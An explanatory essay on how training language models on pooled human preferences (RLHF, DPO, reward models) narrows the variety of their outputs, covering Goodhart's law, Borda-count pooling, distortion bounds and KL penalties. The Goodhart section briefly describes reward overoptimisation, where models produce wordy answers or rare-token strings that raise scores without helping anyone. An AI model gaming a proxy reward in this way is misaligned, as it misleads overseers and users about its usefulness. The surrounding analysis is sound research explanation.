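# Goodhart's law and the hidden loss of variety in AI models trained on pooled human preferences

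## How models are trained on human preferences, and what Goodhart's law says

Developers of chatbots and image generators usually finish training a model by asking people to compare its outputs, then adjusting it to produce more of what they chose. This has made individual answers markedly better, but it can also make a model's answers to the same request far more alike than before, or more like those of every other model. A reader who sees only one answer won't notice the problem. Goodhart's law, which began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy, is the usual name for this kind of problem, in which a measure that tracked a goal well stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure.

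### A language model as a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs y. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x), or π(y) when there is only one prompt. Two people who type the same request get two draws from the same distribution, and how much those draws differ depends on how widely the distribution spreads its probability. The same description applies to image generators, with pictures in place of text.

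Pretraining, the first and longest stage, sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model learns to imitate its sources, both good and bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Some of the spread in a pretrained model's answers is therefore error, which developers are right to train away, but the spread among good answers is worth keeping.

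### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

The classic method for training a chatbot comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them write example answers. They then used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate such answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

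*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation pushes a model to give probability to every example, including the poor ones, and doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. Nathan Lambert observes in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. So the next step collects choices instead of texts. People called raters see two or more outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. InstructGPT's ranking dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and Stiennon's team gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

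Such choices are noisy even under good conditions. Stiennon's team gave its raters detailed instructions, answered their questions and monitored their work. On a subset of the comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

Training needs a number for any output the model might produce, and raters will never see most of them. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which turns a prompt and an output into a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

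P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two outputs for the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a given prompt would not change any prediction.

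That one number combines everything that swayed the raters, including accuracy, tone, format and the framing of the question. Stiennon's team measured the effect of length. Their model had learned to write longer summaries, and when they controlled for length, raters' preference for its summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points but remained clear.

### Reinforcement learning and its optimum

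In the last stage the model writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref)

E[r(y)] is the expected score, or the average score of outputs drawn from π. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before this stage, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from π, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Developers choose the positive number β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

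Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is a poor guide to outputs unlike those in its training data, so the policy should stay near them. The penalty also deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", which in the extreme means giving one answer every time. Tomasz Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), shows where this second effect comes from. The penalty rewards outputs that have a high probability under the reference model and a low probability under the policy itself, and the second part encourages the policy to spread its probability over more outputs. The people who developed the method thus expected a loss of variety and included the penalty partly to limit it. How well it does so depends on β and on how much variety the reference model had to begin with.

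The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results are then rescaled to add up to one. If one output scores β points higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. As β shrinks, the scores go from having little effect on the probabilities to almost entirely determining them. Two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the reference model.

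Rafailov and colleagues showed how to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves this equation for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown scaling constant then cancels, so developers can fit the policy directly to the raters' choices.

RLHF works by the raters' own standard. Ouyang's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of equal size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it captures human values in general.

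### Human ratings, AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on a weighted mix of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. One update that spring added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as a list of explicit criteria, each assessed by an AI judge, with the results combined into a single score.

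Developers differ in how much they rely on human judgement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model grades outputs itself, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a method that keeps pairwise preference data but uses it to train an AI judge, which compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that another Chinese model was trained with a mix of rules, trained reward models and AI judges. Its developers also added answers by expert human writers, because they had found that optimising on model-written text alone led to verbose, formulaic patterns that readers recognise as machine-written.

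Like the 2022 recipe, these systems score one output at a time, whether the score comes from a person's choice, a rubric or a test suite.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the very measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Goodhart's law stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ..." In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

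The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, following an earlier version by Keith Hoskin. Her wording is easier to remember, but Goodhart's own is more exact because it concerns a relation between two quantities, so a reader can ask which relation no longer holds.

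Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* retells a well-known example from a 1950s Soviet cartoon, which may be apocryphal. A nail factory meets its annual production target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The nail weighs what it should, so nobody has lied. Tonnage is a fair guide to a factory's usefulness as long as the factory makes nails in the sizes people need, but the target gives the managers a reason to stop making those sizes.

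In RLHF the reward model's score is a proxy, like the tonnage, that training optimises in place of the real goal. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful people find the chatbot. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while usefulness peaks and then declines, which researchers call overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. An overoptimised model scores well on new examples too, and the problem is what the scores measure. Later writers have divided Goodhart's law into several formal variants, which differ in how the relation between proxy and goal breaks down.

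Lambert's examples of the damage are wordy, confident-sounding answers that help nobody and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. A careful reader could spot either problem by looking at a single answer, but could not detect a loss of variety that way.

### One output and many

A person can check some properties, such as whether an answer is correct, polite or well written, by examining a single output and its prompt. Set-level properties belong only to many outputs taken together. Variety is one, and representativeness is another. If 60 percent of a population favours a proposal and 40 percent opposes it, no single answer that takes a side can reflect the division, but a thousand such answers can. The share of correct answers also describes a set, but it is just an average of checks on single outputs, whereas measuring variety requires comparing outputs with each other.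 For example, the chance that two independent draws from a policy match exactly is the sum of π(y)² over all outputs, which nobody can learn by studying one y.

In February 2025 Lambert asked two leading chatbots from different companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Lambert's lecture uses the results to show how hard it can be to say which of two outputs is better. Both poems are titled "The Optimistic Goldfish", and in both a line about the fish ends with the words "bright and bold". One pair doesn't show how often this happens, but a reader who saw only one of the poems would have no reason to object to the phrase.

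People treat originality as a property of a single work, but it also depends on what other people, and now machines, have written. The phrase "bright and bold" might be fresh in the first goldfish poem and stale in the thousandth. As long as the surrounding literature stays fixed, a well-read judge could score a poem's originality much as they would score its grammar. But once large numbers of the model's own poems join that literature, each new one makes similar poems less original, and a rater comparing two poems can't see how many others like them exist.

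Raters can therefore be right that each poem is good and still not see that the model's poems are getting worse as a set.

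## How many raters' judgements become one score

A reward model gives each output one score, but the choices behind that score come from many people who often disagree. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to them. The formula assumes that raters share one scale of quality and sometimes make errors in applying it, so the fit treats lasting differences in taste as errors.

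### Split taste and shared doubt

Suppose raters compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 60 percent of the choices go to A. This can happen in two ways. Perhaps 60 percent of raters would always pick A and the other 40 percent would always pick B. Or perhaps every rater finds the two answers nearly equal but leans towards A, and would pick it six times in ten. If each comparison comes from a different rater chosen at random, each choice has a 60 percent chance of being A in both cases, so a developer cannot tell which case is true, however many choices between A and B they collect.

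The fitted scores are therefore the same whether every rater is 60 percent sure that A is better, or 60 percent of raters think A is clearly better and the rest think it is clearly worse. In both cases A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the other answer, which is the gap that gives a 60 percent chance of A being preferred. This small gap fits raters who all think A is slightly better, but when taste is split it matches no rater's view. A developer who then gives everyone A loses very little if the raters share the same doubt, but if their taste is split, four people in ten get the answer they like less.

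Asking the same people again would separate the two cases. Firm raters would repeat their choice, while raters who are 60 percent sure would give the same answer twice only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Developers could often do this, because a small team of contractors makes thousands of comparisons. But a standard reward model has no input for the rater's identity, so recording raters' names would not change the scores.

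### Two poems and ten raters

Suppose ten people rate two poems from 0 to 10. All ten give a plain poem 7, while four give an experimental poem 10 and the other six give it 6. The experimental poem has the higher mean, 7.6 against 7. But if each rater votes for the poem they rated higher, the plain poem wins by six votes to four, and a reward model fitted to those votes scores it 0.41 points higher. The results differ because each rater gets one vote, whether they prefer a poem by one point or by three.

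The result changes if raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise, so that each picks the experimental poem with probability σ(their rating of it minus their rating of the plain one). Its four admirers choose it with probability σ(3), about 95 percent. The other six choose it with probability σ(−1), about 27 percent. Its overall share is

0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.269 ≈ 0.54

and it wins about 54–46.

Noise helps here because it makes the strength of a preference affect the vote. If raters always chose the poem they preferred, only the direction of each preference would count. With this kind of noise, people with a weak preference often pick the other poem and people with a strong one rarely do, so over many comparisons the weak preferences partly cancel out. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace the idea to a simpler model of voting by Caragiannis and Procaccia,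 in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to its value to them. The vote totals are then an unbiased estimate of total value.

The logistic curve does this less well because it flattens out. A three-point preference is three times as large as a one-point preference, but it moves a rater's chance of choosing the preferred poem only about twice as far from 50 percent (45 percentage points against 23). Even if the four admirers loved the experimental poem without limit and chose it every time, its share would be only 56 percent. With three admirers instead of four, the experimental poem's mean score is 7.2, still above the plain poem's 7, but it loses 47–53. Its share would stay below half even if those three chose it every time.

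The amount of noise also matters. If the same ten raters were more consistent, choosing with σ of twice the rating difference, the experimental poem would lose 47–53 even with four admirers. The noise also has to depend on the strength of the preference. If every rater clicked the wrong button one time in ten, the experimental poem's share would be 42 percent, close to the 40 percent it would get in a plain vote. Developers have good reasons to want careful, consistent raters, but it is harder to tell how strongly such raters feel from their choices alone.

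### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the standard fit does in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the rater's mood, the instructions the rater was following, and information the rater had but the model lacks.

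Their main theorem concerns the ranking that comes out. Assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any output any score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula then ranks outputs by

BC(a) = the average, over the outputs b in the pool, of P(a preferred to b)

where P is the share of all choices, whoever made them. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule usually described as giving each candidate points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same pooling problem. It too fits one set of score differences to everyone's choices.

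With only two outputs, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, the result depends on which other outputs are in the pool. Suppose the same ten raters, voting firmly, also judge a third poem, which the four admirers rate 8 and the other six rate 5. The experimental poem still loses 60–40 to the plain one, but it beats the third poem every time, so its average is 70 percent. The plain poem wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each of the others, so the experimental poem now gets the highest score. If the third poem is instead one that the four rate 5 and the six rate 6.5, the averages become 80 percent for the plain poem and 40 for the experimental one. The raters' opinions of the two original poems haven't changed, so an unusual work can gain or lose the highest score because of what a developer happened to compare it with.

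The same research shows that pooling ranks outputs by average usefulness if raters' individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Roughly, every output has to divide people to the same degree. The two poems don't meet this condition, because everyone agrees about the plain one and people disagree about the experimental one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover work that a minority loves and most people don't, though the ranking may still be right.

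Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters choose without noise, no procedure that uses only their comparisons can always recover the order of the average ratings. For example, if the four admirers rated the experimental poem 7.5 instead of 10, its mean would drop from 7.6 to 6.6, below the plain poem's, but every vote would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. The Borda count in effect replaces each rater's rating of an output with its percentile among all the outputs, so it tends to give too little weight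 to very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this may sometimes be good, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can also manipulate the Borda count, since they may get a result they prefer by misreporting what they like.

Hidden context can also arise when raters' instructions differ. The researchers used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 percent of the jailbreaks, and a model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 4 percent. A model trained on both halves fell in between, at 25 percent.

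They also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. In one version, differences between outputs accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on a mixture of the two. A large pool of comparisons can therefore contain signs of disagreement, even though the choices between two particular outputs cannot. An output that divides people tends to win a similar share of comparisons against weak and strong rivals, and a single score fits that pattern badly. But random carelessness can produce the same pattern, so such a model can flag an output as disputed but can't establish that raters' tastes differ.

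### How much average usefulness pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues asked how bad the damage can get. They compare RLHF to fitting a reward model to a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices, and they measure what real users lose when a developer optimises for that person. Each user gets some usefulness between 0 and 1 from each output. The distortion of a training method is

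(average usefulness of the best permitted policy) / (average usefulness of the policy the method produces)

in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the poem example, choosing the plain poem costs a factor of 7.6/7, or about 1.09.

The bounds depend on how consistently people choose. A user picks A over B with probability σ(k·(u(A) − u(B))), where u is usefulness to that user and k is a positive number. (The papers write k as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.) When k is small, choices are close to coin flips, and when k is large, people nearly always pick the option they like better. The noisy version of the poem example has k = 10, because one rating point is a tenth of the scale.

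Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

which is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. The proof uses a work that a few people love. Let k be 10 and let just under 5 percent of users get full value from one particular output and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that output and a value of 0.01 from each of the rest. With the right proportions, every output wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other output. The loved output is worth five times as much on average (0.048 against 0.0095), but in the data it looks the same as its rivals, and when there are many rivals, guessing will seldom find it.

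Asking each user for two or more comparisons helps in principle. The few users who love an output pick it almost every time, so a user who has picked it once is slightly more likely than chance to pick it again, and a method could look for that pattern. But the bound still holds for any method that gives little probability to an output that loses head-to-head to every other output. Most respectable voting rules have this property, and so does RLHF. A method with this property will rarely choose an output that most people like slightly less than the others and a few people like enormously, even though the property sounds like common sense.

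How close RLHF comes to this limit depends on where the comparisons come from. Gölz and colleagues showed that when the policy can move any distance from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k, for large k, and at most of order k². When the policy must stay near the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

Their example has three outputs, a, b and c. The majority likes c best, values a at 1/k and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the reference model almost never produces c, so in practice the policy's output is either a or b. Both lose nearly every comparison with c, but b loses slightly less often because the minority always picks it. RLHF therefore scores b above a and puts almost all its probability on b. For k = 10, this happens with a minority of only three in 10,000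 users, even though a is worth more than 300 times as much as b on average. Here pooling wrongly favours an output that a small minority loves, so it doesn't always work against unusual tastes. It can favour or penalise them for reasons unrelated to how many people share them or how strongly those people feel.

The example works only because the comparisons cover very different outputs from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues noted this, and left open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, gives an answer for RLHF with clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range. In a representative range of KL-penalty strengths, the distortion is of order k·B, ignoring logarithmic factors.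 B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. If no output is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, B is at most about 6.9. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

| Method and conditions | Worst-case distortion | Source |
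|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about k/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, free to move any distance from the reference model | between about k and order k² | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, kept near the reference model, with very different comparison data | can grow exponentially with k | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF with clipped scores and a mismatch limited by B | order k·B | Oko and colleagues |
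| RLHF with clipped scores and matching data | order k | Oko and colleagues |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about k/2 in all these settings | Gölz and colleagues |

Nash learning from human feedback, in the last row, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in raters' comparisons, and it does this without fitting a score.

The two papers are compatible, and the later one suggests that the exponential result is a warning about data collection. A developer who asks raters to compare fresh outputs from the model about to be trained is close to the matching case, but one who reuses comparisons between other models' outputs may not be. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That seems fair, but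 "moderate" refers to a guarantee. At k = 10, even the best method can guarantee only a fifth of the achievable average in the worst case, and the example that proves this limit is a work with a few devoted admirers.

Average usefulness is itself a limited standard for such work. Suppose that only two of the ten raters love the experimental poem. Its mean is then 6.8, below the plain poem's 7, and a developer free to choose any policy would maximise the average by never showing it. Distortion would be 1, the best possible value, but two people would never see a poem they would have liked three points better.

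### A trial with coffee

All these bounds assume that people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. As k grows, the noise disappears, the choices no longer show how strongly people feel, and the best possible guarantee gets worse without limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested the noiseless case on real ratings. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one choice per person, in which the person picked the coffee they had rated higher. From these choices they learned policies, which here are rules for how often to serve each coffee. They then used ratings held back from training to measure how much people would enjoy the result.

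Two methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average enjoyment compared with serving all four coffees equally often, but lowered it for several groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning, 1.12 with equal serving and 1.08 with a policy based on each person's groups. These losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst case, which has no upper limit for noise-free choices. However, the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and the study included only four coffees.

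Equal serving did well because none of the coffees was bad. In a parallel trial, an AI model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were factually wrong, and equal serving gave one of them a third of the time. Its worst-group distortion was 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. Spreading the choice widely protects minority tastes only if someone has first removed the bad answers.

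### Twenty-five raters per answer

The theory describes a reward model fitted perfectly to unlimited data. Studying how real reward models behave on disputed outputs requires many opinions about each output, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that existing preference datasets typically have about three raters per item. That is too few to detect a split reliably. If opinion on a pair of answers divides 60–40, three random raters will all agree 28 percent of the time, and their majority will favour the less popular answer 35 percent of the time.

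The paper is mainly about how similar chatbots' answers are, but it also includes a study with unusually many raters per item. It draws on Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each of 50 requests, Jiang and colleagues had people rate 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compare 10 pairs of answers, saying whether their preference was strong or weak. Twenty-five people judged each answer and each pair, which gave 31,250 judgements, made up of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Because the comparisons record the strength of each preference, they can distinguish a group in which everyone leans slightly one way from a group split into two firm camps.

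The raters often disagreed. For many pairs their answers were spread widely over the available options, and for some nearly evenly. The researchers then checked how well automatic scores followed the average human judgement. They tested six reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and two AI judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of grading instructions. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

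The reward models agreed only modestly with the raters, even on the full set of 500 pairs. The best model, from the Tulu 3 project, had a correlation of 0.40 with the raters, and the other five ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. On the 60 percent of pairs that divided the raters most, Tulu's correlation dropped to about 0.15. On the most disputed 65 percent, the Nvidia model's correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.04 and the Skywork model's from 0.17 to 0.02.

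The AI judges' agreement with human raters also fell, though GPT-4o's seems to have fallen less. When the judges gave single answers an overall grade, GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.43 on all answers to 0.37 on the most disputed 16 percent, while Tulu's fell from 0.46 to 0.32. In a related test on pairs of answers, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.24 on all pairs to 0.18 on the 60 percent that raters most often called similar in quality, and Tulu's fell from 0.40 to 0.21.

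Any scoring system would show part of this fall. When raters split evenly, the average difference between two answers is close to zero, and near-ties are harder to rank than clear wins, even for a system that predicts averages well. Agreement fell in much the same way for the probabilities that ordinary language models assign to the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation went from 0.43 on all pairs to 0.25 on the most disputed 60 percent. The figures show that a score is a poor guide to human opinion on disputed answers, but they do not prove that reward models are especially weak at judging them.

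Jiang and colleagues are more worried about the gaps between scores. When people like two answers equally well on average, a good reward model should score them about the same. The reward models in the study often scored them differently, and training then pushes a policy towards one answer even though raters didn't prefer it on average. The outlook for unusual work is therefore less certain than the Borda count alone suggests. A perfectly fitted reward model would at least rank answers by how often raters chose them over the rest of the pool. With the models developers actually have, an answer that half the raters love may score well above or well below its blander rival, for reasons that have little to do with the raters' opinions.

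## Why a score for single outputs cannot ask for variety

Even if developers solved every problem with pooling, so that each output got exactly the right score, training could still lead to a model that gives everyone the same answer. Apart from the KL penalty, training maximises the average score of single outputs, and a varied set of outputs never has a higher average than repeating the best output in the set.

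### Two bedtime stories

Imagine a model that can answer a request for a bedtime story in only two ways, with a story about a lighthouse or a story about a fox. Raters like them equally, and both score 8. If the model tells the lighthouse story with probability p and the fox story the rest of the time, its expected score is

8p + 8(1 − p) = 8

for every value of p. Telling every child about the lighthouse scores exactly as well as choosing between the stories at random.

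Now suppose the reward model is wrong by a hundredth of a point and gives the lighthouse story 8.01. The expected score becomes 8 + 0.01p, which is highest when p = 1, so the best policy never tells the fox story. An even smaller error would lead to the same policy, because the size of the error affects only how much the model gains by always telling one story. Developers can hardly avoid errors this small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means raters choose the lighthouse story 50.25 percent of the time. To reduce the sampling error to a quarter of a percentage point, a developer would need about 40,000 comparisons of this one pair, while Stiennon's team gathered about 65,000 for all its summaries.

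Without a KL penalty, the objective is Σ π(y)r(y), the sum over all outputs of each output's probability times its score. The probabilities add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the scores and can't exceed the highest one. A policy that always gives the same top-scoring output therefore reaches the maximum. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explained that the optimal language model therefore writes only the highest-scoring text, or only the tied texts if several share the highest score. They stressed that bad scores are not the cause, and that they would not want a model that wrote only the best text even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

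The loss of variety is clearest when two responses are nearly tied. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes three responses, two that people like almost equally and one that they strongly dislike. A good model might give the two popular responses about equally often, but a model that maximises the score always gives the one that is very slightly ahead. Even when two stories are exactly tied, the equations in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) imply that training makes the likelier one pull further ahead if the model sometimes tells a third, worse story.

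The same reasoning applies to single tokens. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that needs no raters and rewards a model for choosing tokens to which a fine-tuned model assigns high probability. The best policy under this reward always picks the most likely token, which leads to stock phrases in open-ended writing. Models trained this way produced less varied writing, although their scores on most writing benchmarks rose.

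The argument applies only to separate outputs for the same prompt. A model can still give different answers to different requests, and a rater can mark down a list of ten story ideas if all ten are about lighthouses, because the list is a single output. Some requests also need no variety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one, though they add that a model with a full range of answers also gives some indication of how sure it is.

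### Objectives that depend on the whole distribution

Measures of variety don't behave like averages, because mixing two policies that have no variety can produce one that does. One such measure is the repeat chance, the probability that two independent draws from the policy match. For the two stories it is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 if the model always tells the lighthouse story or always tells the fox story, and 0.5 if it tells each half the time. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), is a common measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 for each of the constant policies and about 0.69 for the even one.

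No fixed score can make the even policy the only optimum, because the expected score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. The even policy's expected score is halfway between those of the two constant policies, so at least one of them does as well or better. The proof extends to any varied policy, since at least one of its outputs must score as high as its average or higher.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied objectives that depend on the whole distribution, under the names "general utilities" and "convex reinforcement learning". The usual theory describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions in a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) replaces this sum with any convex function of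 those frequencies, which the agent tries to minimize. A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two distributions is never above the average of its values for the two, weighted in the same proportions. The repeat chance is convex, and so is negative entropy. For a chatbot answering one prompt, with each whole output counted as an action, the frequencies are the policy π.

Such objectives include exploring an environment as evenly as possible, imitating an expert's behaviour and keeping within limits. Zahavy and colleagues proved that for some of them, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies. This is because, as in the story example, every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a goal such as maximum entropy may require randomising.

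The paper's title is still accurate, because a reward can be enough if it changes during training. The method is a game in which one player sets the reward and the other trains a policy to maximise it. In the simplest version, the first player bases each new reward on the average of all the policies so far. Suppose the objective for the two stories is the expected score minus the repeat chance. The reward for story y is then

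r(y) − 2·π̄(y)

where π̄(y) is the share of the time the model has told that story, averaged over earlier rounds. Let the lighthouse story score 8.1 and the fox story 8. If the model has told the lighthouse story 80 percent of the time, the rewards are 6.5 for the lighthouse and 7.6 for the fox, so training now favours the fox. The rewards balance at 7.05 each when the lighthouse story has a share of 52.5 percent. A scoring error of a tenth of a point thus moves the best policy by two and a half percentage points instead of eliminating a story.

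But a developer can't calculate the balanced rewards once and keep them, because the rewards have to adjust as the model's outputs change. If both stories earn a fixed 7.05, every policy has the same expected reward, and any small error in the rewards can again lead the model to produce only one of the stories.

The guarantee from Zahavy and colleagues covers only the average of the policies from all the rounds, which is a further problem for anyone who wants to release a model. If each round trains the policy all the way to its optimum, the model may tell only the lighthouse story in one round and only the fox story in the next. To give users the variety of the average, a company would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each request.

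Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, apply similar mathematics to image generators and include a KL penalty. Their optimum has the same form as the one for ordinary RLHF:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r_eff(y; π*)/β)

Here r_eff, the effective reward, combines the ordinary score with a term that depends on the whole distribution. Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, it cannot be calculated directly from a table of scores. Training approaches π* by repeatedly estimating the effective reward from the model's current images.

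The theory lets developers choose how to measure variety, but the simple measures are poor guides to what readers want. Two long stories almost never match word for word, so the chance of a repeat can be close to zero even if every story is about the same lighthouse keeper. Entropy also rises when a model produces more kinds of nonsense. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bonus for entropy gives every output some probability, including very bad ones, and can rank a worse but more random policy above a better one. A useful measure has to account for how similar two outputs are, and developers still need a score for quality.

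### The exception under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the argument because it is not linear. It includes the policy's entropy, multiplied by β. With the penalty, the objective has one optimum, and if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the model can't collapse to a single answer. That is strictly true, but the optimal policy can still give almost all the probability to one answer and only one in a billion to another.

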